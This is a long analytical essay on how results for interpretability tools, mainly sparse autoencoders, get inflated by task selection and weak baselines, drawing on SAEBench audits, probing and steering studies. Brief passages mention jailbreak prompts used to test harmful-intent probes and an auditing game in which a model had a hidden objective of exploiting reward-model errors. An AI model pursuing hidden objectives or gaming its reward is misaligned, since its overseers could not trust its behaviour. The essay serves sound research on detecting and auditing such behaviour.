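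An SAE could represent the circle in two sensible ways. A small group of latents could cover the whole plane, so that their combined strengths give the position on the circle. Or each latent could cover one stretch of the circle, perhaps a single day. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs tend to produce a fragmented mixture of the two, in which the circle is hard to recognize from any single latent. They recommend looking for groups of latents that belong together.

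A benchmark that pairs each learned direction with a true one can't score this, because the circle has no single true direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features but expect scoring them to be difficult. Their benchmark also leaves out most other geometry. Its feature directions are essentially random apart from a step that spreads them out, so the directions for related concepts are no more alike than those for unrelated ones, whereas in a real model they may well resemble each other. The synthetic features also have no text attached and no later layers that use them, so the benchmark can't test whether a person could name a learned feature or whether removing it would change what a model writes.

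These gaps affect the meaning of poor scores as well as good ones. The argument that SynthSAEBench is a minimum test depends on linear features being the easy case for every design. That is reasonable for SAEs built to find single directions, but an SAE built to represent circles or clusters might score badly on it and still find more in a real model.

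## How authors' choice of tasks and metrics inflates results

Even if no single testbed favored a method, researchers could still inflate its results by trying several testbeds and reporting the ones where it did well. They can do this in good faith. Someone with a new interpretability tool will usually run it on a handful of tasks, with various metrics and settings, partly to find out what it is good for. Some tasks turn out to be badly posed, others give muddled results, and space in a paper is limited, so keeping the tasks where the tool clearly works seems like good presentation. But a tool can do well on a task by luck, and readers can't tell whether it did if they never hear about the other tasks.

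### The best of ten tasks

Suppose a new method is exactly as good as the baseline on every task. Its measured advantage is then pure noise, which might come from the choice of test examples or from the random seed. Let the noise be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, and independent from task to task. If researchers try k tasks and report the best one, the probability that the reported advantage is below x is

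P(best < x) = Φ(x/5)ᵏ

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The average of this distribution grows with the number of tasks:

| Tasks tried | Average advantage on the best task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 11.2 |

A method that adds nothing has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing on all ten tasks. If researchers report its three best tasks instead of one, its average advantage drops to 5.3 points, which still looks respectable. If the method really is 3 points better on every task, the best of its ten results will show a 10.7-point advantage on average. Readers can't work back from 10.7 to 3 without knowing how many tasks the researchers tried.

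Trying several metrics on the same task has a similar but weaker effect, because scores from the same run tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten averages 5.4 points instead of 7.7.

Selection also inflates results when the differences between tasks are real. Suppose a method helps on some tasks and hurts on others, with an average effect of zero, a standard deviation of 4 points between tasks, and noise of 3 points. The total spread is still 5 points (4² + 3² = 5²), so the best result from ten tasks still averages 7.7 points. Repeating the experiment on that task will show an advantage of about 4.9 points, because the method does suit it, but the expected advantage on a new task is zero. A successful replication on the original task therefore doesn't rule out selection.

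### New methods in their inventors' papers and elsewhere

To measure the effect in practice, we need the same comparison from people who have a stake in the result and from people who don't. The most direct studies of this kind come from bioinformatics and statistics. In *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012), Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster argued for neutral comparisons and described researchers searching for a dataset on which their new method beats the existing ones. They also surveyed articles in seven computational science journals, and according to *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018), none of the surveyed papers that proposed a new method reported a negative assessment of it. By itself this proves little, since researchers have good reason to abandon methods that don't work.

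In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) went further by following the same pairs of methods across papers. The methods clean up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. Each pair was compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in at least one later paper whose authors had invented neither. Because each pair serves as its own control, general progress in the field can't explain the gap between the original results and the later ones.

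| What counts as one comparison | Newer method won in its own paper | Newer method won in later neutral papers |
|---|---|---|
| A whole paper | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 64.3% (49.5 of 77) |
| One part of a paper's evaluation | 83.2% (136.5 of 164) | 61.2% (408.5 of 667) |

(A tie counts as half a win.)

The newer methods still won more than half of the neutral comparisons, so they were better on average, but by much less than their inventors' results suggested. The figures are rough because Buchka and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral, and they counted wins without measuring how large the wins were. Some of the "neutral" papers also introduced a third method of their own, and Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster had warned that authors in that position may not give the competing methods much attention.

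Researchers can favor their own method through debugging as well as through their choice of datasets. Buchka and colleagues point out that people who see a strikingly bad result for their own method will probably look for a bug, but may simply accept the same result for a competitor. This uneven checking biases the comparison even though each correction is legitimate.

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tested the role of study design by swapping the evaluations within two pairs of methods. They evaluated each method using the datasets, competing methods and criteria from the evaluation of the other method in its pair. One pair sorts cancer patients into subtypes, and the other finds genes whose activity differs between two groups.

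| Method | Purpose | In its inventors' design | In its rival's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Cancer subtypes | Clearly the best | Among the three worst at finding subtypes with different survival |
| NEMO | Cancer subtypes | Best or close to it on most criteria | Still the best, by a smaller margin than PINSPlus had there |
| SFMEB | Gene activity | First in 13 of 15 settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings |
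| MBCdeg | Gene activity | Good, apart from some settings where it failed | Last in 10 of 15 settings |

The datasets made the most difference. This is surprising for the cancer methods, because both teams used the same public archive. All ten cancer types in NEMO's design also appeared in the PINSPlus design, where PINSPlus found significant survival differences for nine of them. PINSPlus did poorly on the same cancers after the NEMO team's preprocessing, a choice few readers would think to ask about.

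NEMO held up best, and its authors also had the least freedom to choose how to test it. They reused the datasets, competitors and criteria from their earlier benchmark study, so they had made most of these decisions before they had NEMO's results. One case isn't enough to show that this is why NEMO did well, and four methods are too few to estimate how often a new method disappoints.

Nießl and colleagues argue that honest researchers tend to resolve ambiguous choices in the direction they hope for, and then find good reasons for the decision. They don't assume that any of the four teams tuned its design to favor its method. They also give two explanations that involve no bias. Inventors know how to set up their own method, so outsiders may use it badly. The rival's data may also not need the method's main strength. For example, SFMEB's main attraction is that it doesn't require normalizing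 the data, a step that can go wrong, but the settings from its rival's paper didn't test this. Both explanations could apply to interpretability tools too, since an investigator has to know what to ask an activation oracle and when to believe it.

The evidence from machine learning is less direct. SMOTE (2002) helps classifiers learn a rare class by creating artificial examples between real ones. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen et al., 2026) collected 1,511 published comparisons between SMOTE and other methods. Papers proposing a new method reported that it beat SMOTE in 79.0% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found that the gains shrink when researchers use a strong classifier and tune its decision threshold. Those studies changed both the conditions and who ran the comparisons, so selection may explain only part of the shrinkage.

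Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from networks of connected items. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly worse than it had in an already published paper. If that method is a baseline, the new method looks better than it should. However, a paper with a long results table is more likely to contain at least one such discrepancy. Ritzert also compares each score with the best published score for the same method, which is the maximum of many noisy runs and so is subject to the same inflation as the best of ten tasks.

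Ritzert's data also show that poor tasks can stay popular. In 57.3% of the papers that use a dataset called Cornell, every graph method scores below the best published result for a plain neural network that ignores the graph's connections. Such a dataset is a weak test of whether a method makes good use of a graph. Yet 42.4% of the 2025 conference papers that used any of five common groups of datasets still used the group that includes Cornell.

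None of these studies examined interpretability or auditing tools, so their percentages don't apply to those tools. Interpretability researchers have fewer standard datasets and often design a new task for a new tool, which gives them more freedom in choosing tasks and metrics. But people who build these tools have also published some of the most damaging results about them.

### A demonstration that became a benchmark

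Researchers who propose a new SAE usually compare it with older ones on SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. Two of its scores, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), grew out of SHIFT, a demonstration that Samuel Marks and colleagues published to show a practical use for SAEs. Their classifier was supposed to identify people's professions from short biographies but had also learned to rely on gender. They made it rely on gender less by removing the SAE latents that seemed to be about gender, without using any labeled data that separated gender from profession.

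SCR turns this into a number. Researchers train a probe on data where, for example, every doctor is male, remove the N latents most associated with gender, and test the probe on balanced data:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy of the biased probe) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy of the biased probe)

A score of 1 means that removing the latents closed the whole gap. SCR chooses the latents automatically by comparing their average activations on examples labeled by gender. SHIFT was meant to work without those labels, so a good SCR score is not evidence that it works when they are unavailable.

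TPP trains a separate probe for each of several professions, then removes the N SAE latents whose absence most reduces one probe's accuracy. The score is that probe's accuracy loss minus the average loss for the other probes. It should be high if the SAE represents each profession with its own latents.

David Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. As one check of whether scores improve as an SAE trains, Chanin trained four SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and scored them repeatedly over 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP scores got worse during training. With the usual 10 removed, SCR scores got worse for two of the four SAEs, while TPP scores improved for all of them.

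A falling score isn't proof that the score is wrong. An SAE can get better at reconstructing activations while its features get worse, as happens with absorption, and a good metric should then fall. Chanin therefore also scored 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and how closely the learned directions matched the true ones:

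| Latents removed | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 |

At its usual setting, TPP was essentially unrelated to the quality of the directions. SCR did better with 10 latents removed, but a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, still scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 removed, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores.

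The two checks give conflicting results for TPP with 500 latents removed. It fell during training on the real model but rose with the quality of the directions on synthetic data. However, its correlation with the SAEs' F1 scores was −0.49. The audit gives good reason to distrust TPP but doesn't establish what it measures. The synthetic evidence also comes from a benchmark that Chanin helped create. Across variants of that benchmark, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, although each variant had only five trained SAEs.

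### How often the winner depends on the seed

Chanin also ran the tests five times on one unchanged SAE, so that any difference between runs was noise from the test itself. If s is the standard deviation of those runs, two SAEs scored once each have to differ by about 3.93s before the difference is significant at the 5% level. (The factor would be 2.77 if s were known exactly, but five runs give only a rough estimate.)

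| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

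Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few latents (five in this table). The 113-dataset version, which follows Kantamneni and colleagues, was the most reliable test in the audit. For TPP with 50 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score.

Sparse probing is reliable, but it doesn't measure whether an SAE's output directions are correct. When Chanin shuffled those directions, so that latents still fired at the right times but pointed the wrong way, the 113-dataset sparse probing score didn't change, while SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero. Someone who dropped SCR and TPP and relied only on sparse probing would miss this kind of damage.

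Training an SAE is also partly random. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which differed in a single setting, with three random seeds each. There were 34 scores, including the same tests at different settings, and Chanin recorded which variant came first on each one for each seed:

| Different winners across three seeds | Scores | Expected if the four variants were equally good |
|---|---|---|
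| 1 | 9 | about 2 |
| 2 | 16 | about 19 |
| 3 | 9 | about 13 |

The last column assumes each winner is drawn at random from the four variants. Nine scores had a different winner every time, which is no more than chance would produce, as Chanin notes. Another nine had the same winner every time, which is more than chance would produce, although five of them are basic measures of reconstruction and likely to agree with one another. SCR and TPP at their usual setting were both among the scores with three different winners.

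Even if the four variants were equally good, each would come first on eight or nine of the 34 scores on average, so the inventor of any of them could select several favorable results. The scores ranked the four very different SAEs in the longer training run fairly consistently, with an average rank correlation of +0.44. For the similar variants, the correlation was only +0.08, so the winner depended largely on which score was chosen.

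A single noisy test is as likely to understate a design's quality as to overstate it, but the best of k results tends to overstate it. The expected inflation is proportional to the results' standard deviation. The audit doesn't show that anyone picked SCR or TPP because they make SAEs look good.

### Could a model guess the published causes?

Case studies are even more open to selection, because authors pick the individual examples. In the four published case studies of natural language autoencoders, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. Karvonen and colleagues asked Opus 4.1 and 4.5 for their top five hypotheses, ten times for each behavior, and Opus 4.8 judged which hypothesis, if any, matched the cause given in the original work.

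| Behavior | Published cause | Opus 4.1: first guess / first three | Opus 4.5: first guess / first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Training prompts translated into English, with replies left untranslated | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Gives the right answer while ignoring a calculator's wrong one | It had already worked out the answer while reading the problem | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
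| Completes a rhyming couplet | It had a rhyme word in mind before starting the second line | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
| Keeps stating a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicts | It had memorized the problem with a wrong answer | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

The published cause was the models' first guess in 57 of the 80 attempts and among their first three in 74. Both models' training data ended before the autoencoder work appeared, so it couldn't have included that work's conclusions, though it might have included descriptions of similar behaviors. Karvonen and colleagues knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Roughly matching a cause is also easier than identifying the faulty training examples.

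The result weakens these examples as evidence that the tool finds causes nobody would think of, though it doesn't show that the tool never does. Authors who want a convincing case study will look for a cause that they can confirm and that readers will find sensible, and such causes are probably easier to guess than most. We also can't estimate how useful the tool will be on the next odd behavior from successes alone. We would need to know how many behaviors the researchers tried to explain and how often the tool pointed in the wrong direction.

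Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model could usually produce a roughly correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, investigators mainly need help deciding which guess is right, and the team's main experiment studied that problem. The team does see a use for tools that generate hypotheses when there is no specific behavior to explain, such as flagging unusual descriptions across many transcripts.

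### Possibility and average benefit

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has made a similar complaint about SAEs. After Nanda's team found that SAE-based probes did worse than ordinary ones, Nanda wrote in an online discussion that the few successes on downstream tasks felt "niche and contrived", or were limited to discovery. Nanda argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, researchers shouldn't have to search so hard for good uses. This was one of several reasons Nanda lost confidence in SAEs, along with other failed applications and known flaws such as absorption.

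Defenders reply that early demonstrations are meant to show what is possible, not how much a tool helps on average. Marks, who took part in the same discussion, described SHIFT in roughly this way, as an attempt to find out what people could do with even a little insight into a model's workings. On this view, it makes sense to look for a task that suits the tool, since a single example can prove that something can be done.

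That is a fair defense against the charge of choosing a convenient task, but the example still needs a strong baseline. Someone later found that deleting certain words worked well on the biography task. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. But Marks still thought the argument was sound, because almost no other method could in principle remove a spurious cue without labeled data that isolates it. To support that argument with results, researchers would need a task where deleting words fails and SHIFT works.

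A demonstration can't support a claim about average benefit, however strong its baseline. The trouble with SCR and TPP began when a task chosen to show that something was possible became a standard measure of quality. Choosing tasks can also make a tool look worse than it is. Marks objected that some of the negative results came from applications where there was never much reason to expect interpretability to help. Under the same assumptions as before, a critic who tried ten tasks and reported only the worst would make a tool that equals its baseline look 7.7 points worse.

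## What happens to sparse autoencoders when strong baselines are added

A weak baseline can inflate a method's advantage even when researchers report every task they tried. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-documented example, partly because people who had hoped SAEs would succeed did much of the checking. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, who led one of the largest comparisons, wrote afterward that promising results had repeatedly misled them, and that the improvements disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

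### SAE probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues devised the quiver of arrows to compare SAE probes with strong baselines. The 113 tasks include judging whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether one statement follows from another. For each task, the team ran the text through Gemma 2 9B and trained probes on the activation at the last token. An SAE probe is also a logistic regression, but its inputs are the strengths of the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

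The SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They might still organize it better. If one latent already stands for grammatical errors, a probe could find it from a few examples, whereas a probe with thousands of raw numbers to work with could easily fit an accidental pattern. Any such benefit should be largest where ordinary probes struggle, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested four difficult conditions:

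| Condition | What they varied | What they compared | Effect of SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | The toolkit with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | The toolkit with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe and logistic regression | No average gain |
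| Shifted data | Test text altered in 8 tasks, for example by translation | One SAE probe and logistic regression | Often worse |

The score was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. In the harder conditions, it picked SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but the score still didn't improve meaningfully.

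It may seem odd that an extra tool can lower the score, since a practitioner could always ignore it. But the practitioner has to choose before seeing the test data, and will sometimes choose an SAE probe that did best on the validation data by luck. Counting wins on the test data hides this problem, as in this invented example:

| Task | Baseline, validation | SAE, validation | Baseline, test | SAE, test |
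|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| D | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The SAE has the higher test score on two of the four tasks. If we take the better test score on each task, adding the SAE seems to raise the average from 0.8675 to 0.88. A practitioner choosing by validation score would use the SAE on B and C and get an average of 0.87, missing four-fifths of the apparent gain. Kantamneni and Engels at first made the same mistake of taking the best test score. SAEs seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets, but they couldn't reliably choose the right method from the validation data.

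The procedure works only if the validation data resemble the test data. Flipped labels and shifted text break that assumption, so the team compared single probes in those conditions. They also used the layer where the baselines did best, which favors the baselines, but they used test scores to narrow down the SAEs, which gives the SAEs a small advantage.

One task shows why SAE probes can fail on shifted data. A latent that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the test text into French. Although the latent had a clear meaning, that meaning was narrower than the task required, so the latent didn't respond to the French phrase.

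Newer SAE designs didn't help much. Across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, probing scores rose slightly, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Successes that simpler methods matched

SAEs looked more useful for finding faults in the datasets. In one dataset, people had labeled sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to detect bad grammar activated on some sentences labeled grammatical, and most of those were in fact ungrammatical. But ordinary logistic regression, trained on the same faulty labels, also flagged such sentences.

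Kantamneni and colleagues then had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with a quarter of the original labels. Judged by these votes, the latent, the logistic regression and the original labels were about equally accurate overall. The latent did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabeled sentences, so it must have done worse on the correctly labeled ones. Someone looking for labeling errors might still prefer the latent.

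Another dataset's task was to tell ChatGPT's writing from human writing. One latent reached an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to periods. The AI texts more often ended with a period and the human texts with a space, so a probe could do well without learning anything about style. To see whether a simpler method could expose the flaw, the team ran the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

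The clearest effect of a missing baseline came from probes that read a whole text. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a biology-related task. Their SAE probe used the highest value that each latent reached anywhere in the prompt. Their baseline did the same with each coordinate of the activation, which works poorly because a single coordinate usually has no particular meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline that learns which tokens to attend to:

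score = Σₜ aₜ(xₜ · v), where aₜ is proportional to exp(xₜ · q) and the weights aₜ add up to 1

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and training sets the vectors q and v. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won changed as follows:

| SAE probe | Baseline | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Whole text | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Better of last token and whole text on validation data | 8.7% |

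More than half of the 19.6% disappeared without any change in the type of task, so planted signals can't explain the drop. The lost advantage came from the SAE probe using more of the text than the probe it was compared with.

All these baselines also read activations, so they are white-box tools like the SAE. The results are evidence against one elaborate way of reading activations, but they don't show that someone limited to a model's outputs could have done as well.

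### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs and wanted to know whether they helped with a task that people outside the field care about. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on probes that detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. The hard part was recognizing unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The test set came from different datasets and included jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that were new to the probes. It also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous-sounding prompt in capital letters.

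An ordinary linear probe generalized better than the SAE probes. The team had expected the reverse, because a probe that depends on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental features of its training data. The linear probe, trained on 4,046 prompts, had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on 3,850 unfamiliar ones. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 latents, the SAE probe was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

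The team also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, so it could use everything the SAE had kept, not just a few latents. It scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction was therefore missing some information that helps a probe recognize new kinds of harmful prompts.

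The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. They kept SAEs as one tool among several and planned to work on other subjects, including deceptive model organisms and comparisons between models. Smith and colleagues said the probing result alone wouldn't have justified the change, but other groups had found similar failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models.

SAEs made one contribution that the scores don't reflect. Early in the project, a latent for question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. This cleanup may have helped the linear probe, which outperformed the SAEs, because the probe could otherwise have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. The team thinks it might have found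 the differences without SAEs, given more time.

### Steering against a plain instruction

For steering, the simplest baseline is to tell the model what to write about. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a range of other methods on 500 concepts and two Gemma models, and also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction, and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

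| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

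Difference in means takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. It needs almost no computation, and it beat SAEs at both detection and steering. But no baseline is strong at both tasks. The linear probe, for example, is one of the best methods for detection but steers worse than an SAE.

The word-count baseline doesn't use the model's internals, yet it detects concepts about as well as the best SAE latents. It can do this because a language model wrote the example texts, and its wording reveals the concepts. A detection score of 0.91 on this test is therefore poor evidence that a method has found anything in the activations.

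Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from SAE latent descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. This should favor SAEs, because each concept is supposed to have its own latent. But a language model wrote the descriptions, and they often miss what the latent responds to. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the poor SAE scores. Labeled examples helped them pick much better latents for detection, but not for steering.

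In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to give SAEs a fairer test by labeling the latents differently. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They labeled a latent with a tag if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. Steering with the 50 best matches from each forum brought SAEs close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, although prompting was still better.

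This shows that some SAE latents steer well, and that their Neuronpedia descriptions had obscured this. It is weaker evidence that SAEs rival LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts that matched a latent well, so the selection of test concepts depended on the SAE. These concepts were also easier, since prompting scored higher on them than on the original ones. The LoRA score comes from the original concepts, and LoRA might also have scored higher on the new ones.

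Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is a demanding baseline because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Asking is the better method for someone who only wants a poem about baseball. But steering can also test whether a latent's label is right, which a prompt can't do. If increasing the activation of a latent labeled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label probably reflects more than a coincidence in one dataset.

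### Autoencoders with random parts

An SAE can also score well without learning the right features. Korznikov and colleagues found this in the synthetic test, where three of four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

This is partly because some features were much more common than others. Their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million samples to 6 in 100, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance by learning the common features and roughly approximating the rest, and the features the SAEs recovered were mostly common ones.

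Unequal frequencies are only part of the problem. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 out of 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. The rankings also depend on the setup. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs were the best on SynthSAEBench, but Korznikov and colleagues ranked them last on the same benchmark using the settings from their own synthetic test.

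Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so for real activations the team built SAEs that could learn only in part. They set the directions in either the encoder or the decoder at random and restricted how these could change:

| Version | What stays random | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Every output direction | When each latent fires |
| Frozen encoder | The direction each latent responds to | The firing thresholds and the output directions |
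| Soft-frozen decoder | Output directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random start | Everything else, and small changes of direction |

If a benchmark gives one of these versions the same score as a fully trained SAE, a good score on it can't show that the SAE learned both parts properly. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

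| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Causal editing tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact without disturbing others. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The team also measured how well a language model could use a short description of a latent to predict when it fires. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.88.

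The probing results are the most damaging to SAEs. The best latent in the fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above the 0.50 expected from guessing. With a frozen decoder the gain is 0.19, or 87% as much, and even with a frozen encoder it is 0.14. An SAE has tens of thousands of latents, so some will track almost any concept by chance.

The match that Korznikov and colleagues report between the baselines and trained SAEs is partly a selection effect, because they compare the trained SAE with whichever restricted version does best on each test. The frozen decoder comes closest in probing but is far behind in causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does well in causal editing but falls behind in probing. Across several layers, models and designs, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing, 20 of 30 on causal editing, and all 30 on variance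 explained.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The restriction prevents a latent from matching a feature exactly, but the latent can still get much closer to it than chance. An SAE with a frozen decoder can also still learn when its latents should fire, which is all that probing measures. These baselines show that a good benchmark score doesn't prove an SAE has found the model's features. They don't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a critique of the evaluations rather than of SAEs themselves.

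### Finding concepts nobody has labeled

Defenders of SAEs object that probing and steering are the wrong tasks to judge them by. Anyone who trains a linear probe already knows which concept to look for and has labeled examples of it. An SAE needs no labels, so it might find a concept that nobody thought to look for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) makes this case by separating tasks that take a concept as input from tasks that produce one as output. The negative results come from tasks where the concept is an input, while the successes the paper surveys come from tasks where it is an output, such as finding an unsuspected source of bias or a new predictor of someone's health.

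The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't by itself show that SAEs find unknown concepts better than other methods do. Clustering also works without labels, and a language model can read two sets of texts and suggest how they differ. In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, one member of the team agreed that SAEs could be useful for generating hypotheses, but was unsure whether they did this better than simpler methods, including ones that need no access to the model's internals.

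Marks made a different objection. Even an SAE that broke activations perfectly into human concepts, with nothing missing, might not produce better probes, because a classifier that relies on a few concepts won't necessarily generalize better. Kantamneni and colleagues accept a similar limitation of their own study. Marks's objection is a good reply to the results for probes that use only a few latents, but not to DeepMind's test of the reconstructions, where the real SAEs lost information that a perfect one would have kept.

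Marks also thinks that discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability, and that more of it comes from overseeing parts of a model's thinking that labeled data can't isolate. So even if SAEs failed at discovery, some people who work on them would still have another reason to value them.

The faulty datasets come closest to testing discovery in these studies, but they don't settle whether simple methods can discover faults as well as SAEs can. Simple methods matched the SAEs, but Kantamneni and colleagues had used SAEs to find the faults before they tried logistic regression. They already knew that punctuation was the problem when they checked whether the probe responded to it, and confirming a known fault is much easier than noticing an unknown one. Similarly, in Anthropic's auditing game, the search engine matched the SAE only after the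 investigators knew which phrase had worked.

Kantamneni and Engels add that SAEs made the work much easier, because Neuronpedia already had descriptions of the latents. They also suspect that their simple method would miss a misleading cue that was only the second or third most important, since a linear probe combines everything it uses into one direction. An SAE lists its latents separately, so a person can look further down the list.

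A fairer test would give two teams the same flawed dataset and the same few hours, without telling them what was wrong. One team would have SAEs and the other would have only simpler methods. Kantamneni and Engels think SAEs might win under time pressure, though part of the advantage could come from Neuronpedia's ready-made descriptions. To control for that, the other team would need equally convenient software for its own methods.

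## Auditing tools compared with black-box questioning

Anthropic's auditing game was a contest of roughly that kind, since none of the four teams knew what was wrong with the model. But the clearest difference between the winners and the loser was access to training data, not to SAEs. Anthropic gave three teams a representative sample of the data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team got no data and failed. (Access to the model itself also varied between teams.)

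After an open-ended investigation, each team received one example of the model's odd behavior and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. The winners found the few documents that described the reward-model errors, and could then read off the full list or ask the model for it. SAEs mainly helped find those documents quickly. One researcher did so in 90 minutes, though a search engine later found them from the same phrase. Unlike a search engine, SAEs also let Anthropic test what caused a behavior. Switching the features for reward-model errors on and off showed that these features caused the model to put chocolate in an omelette.

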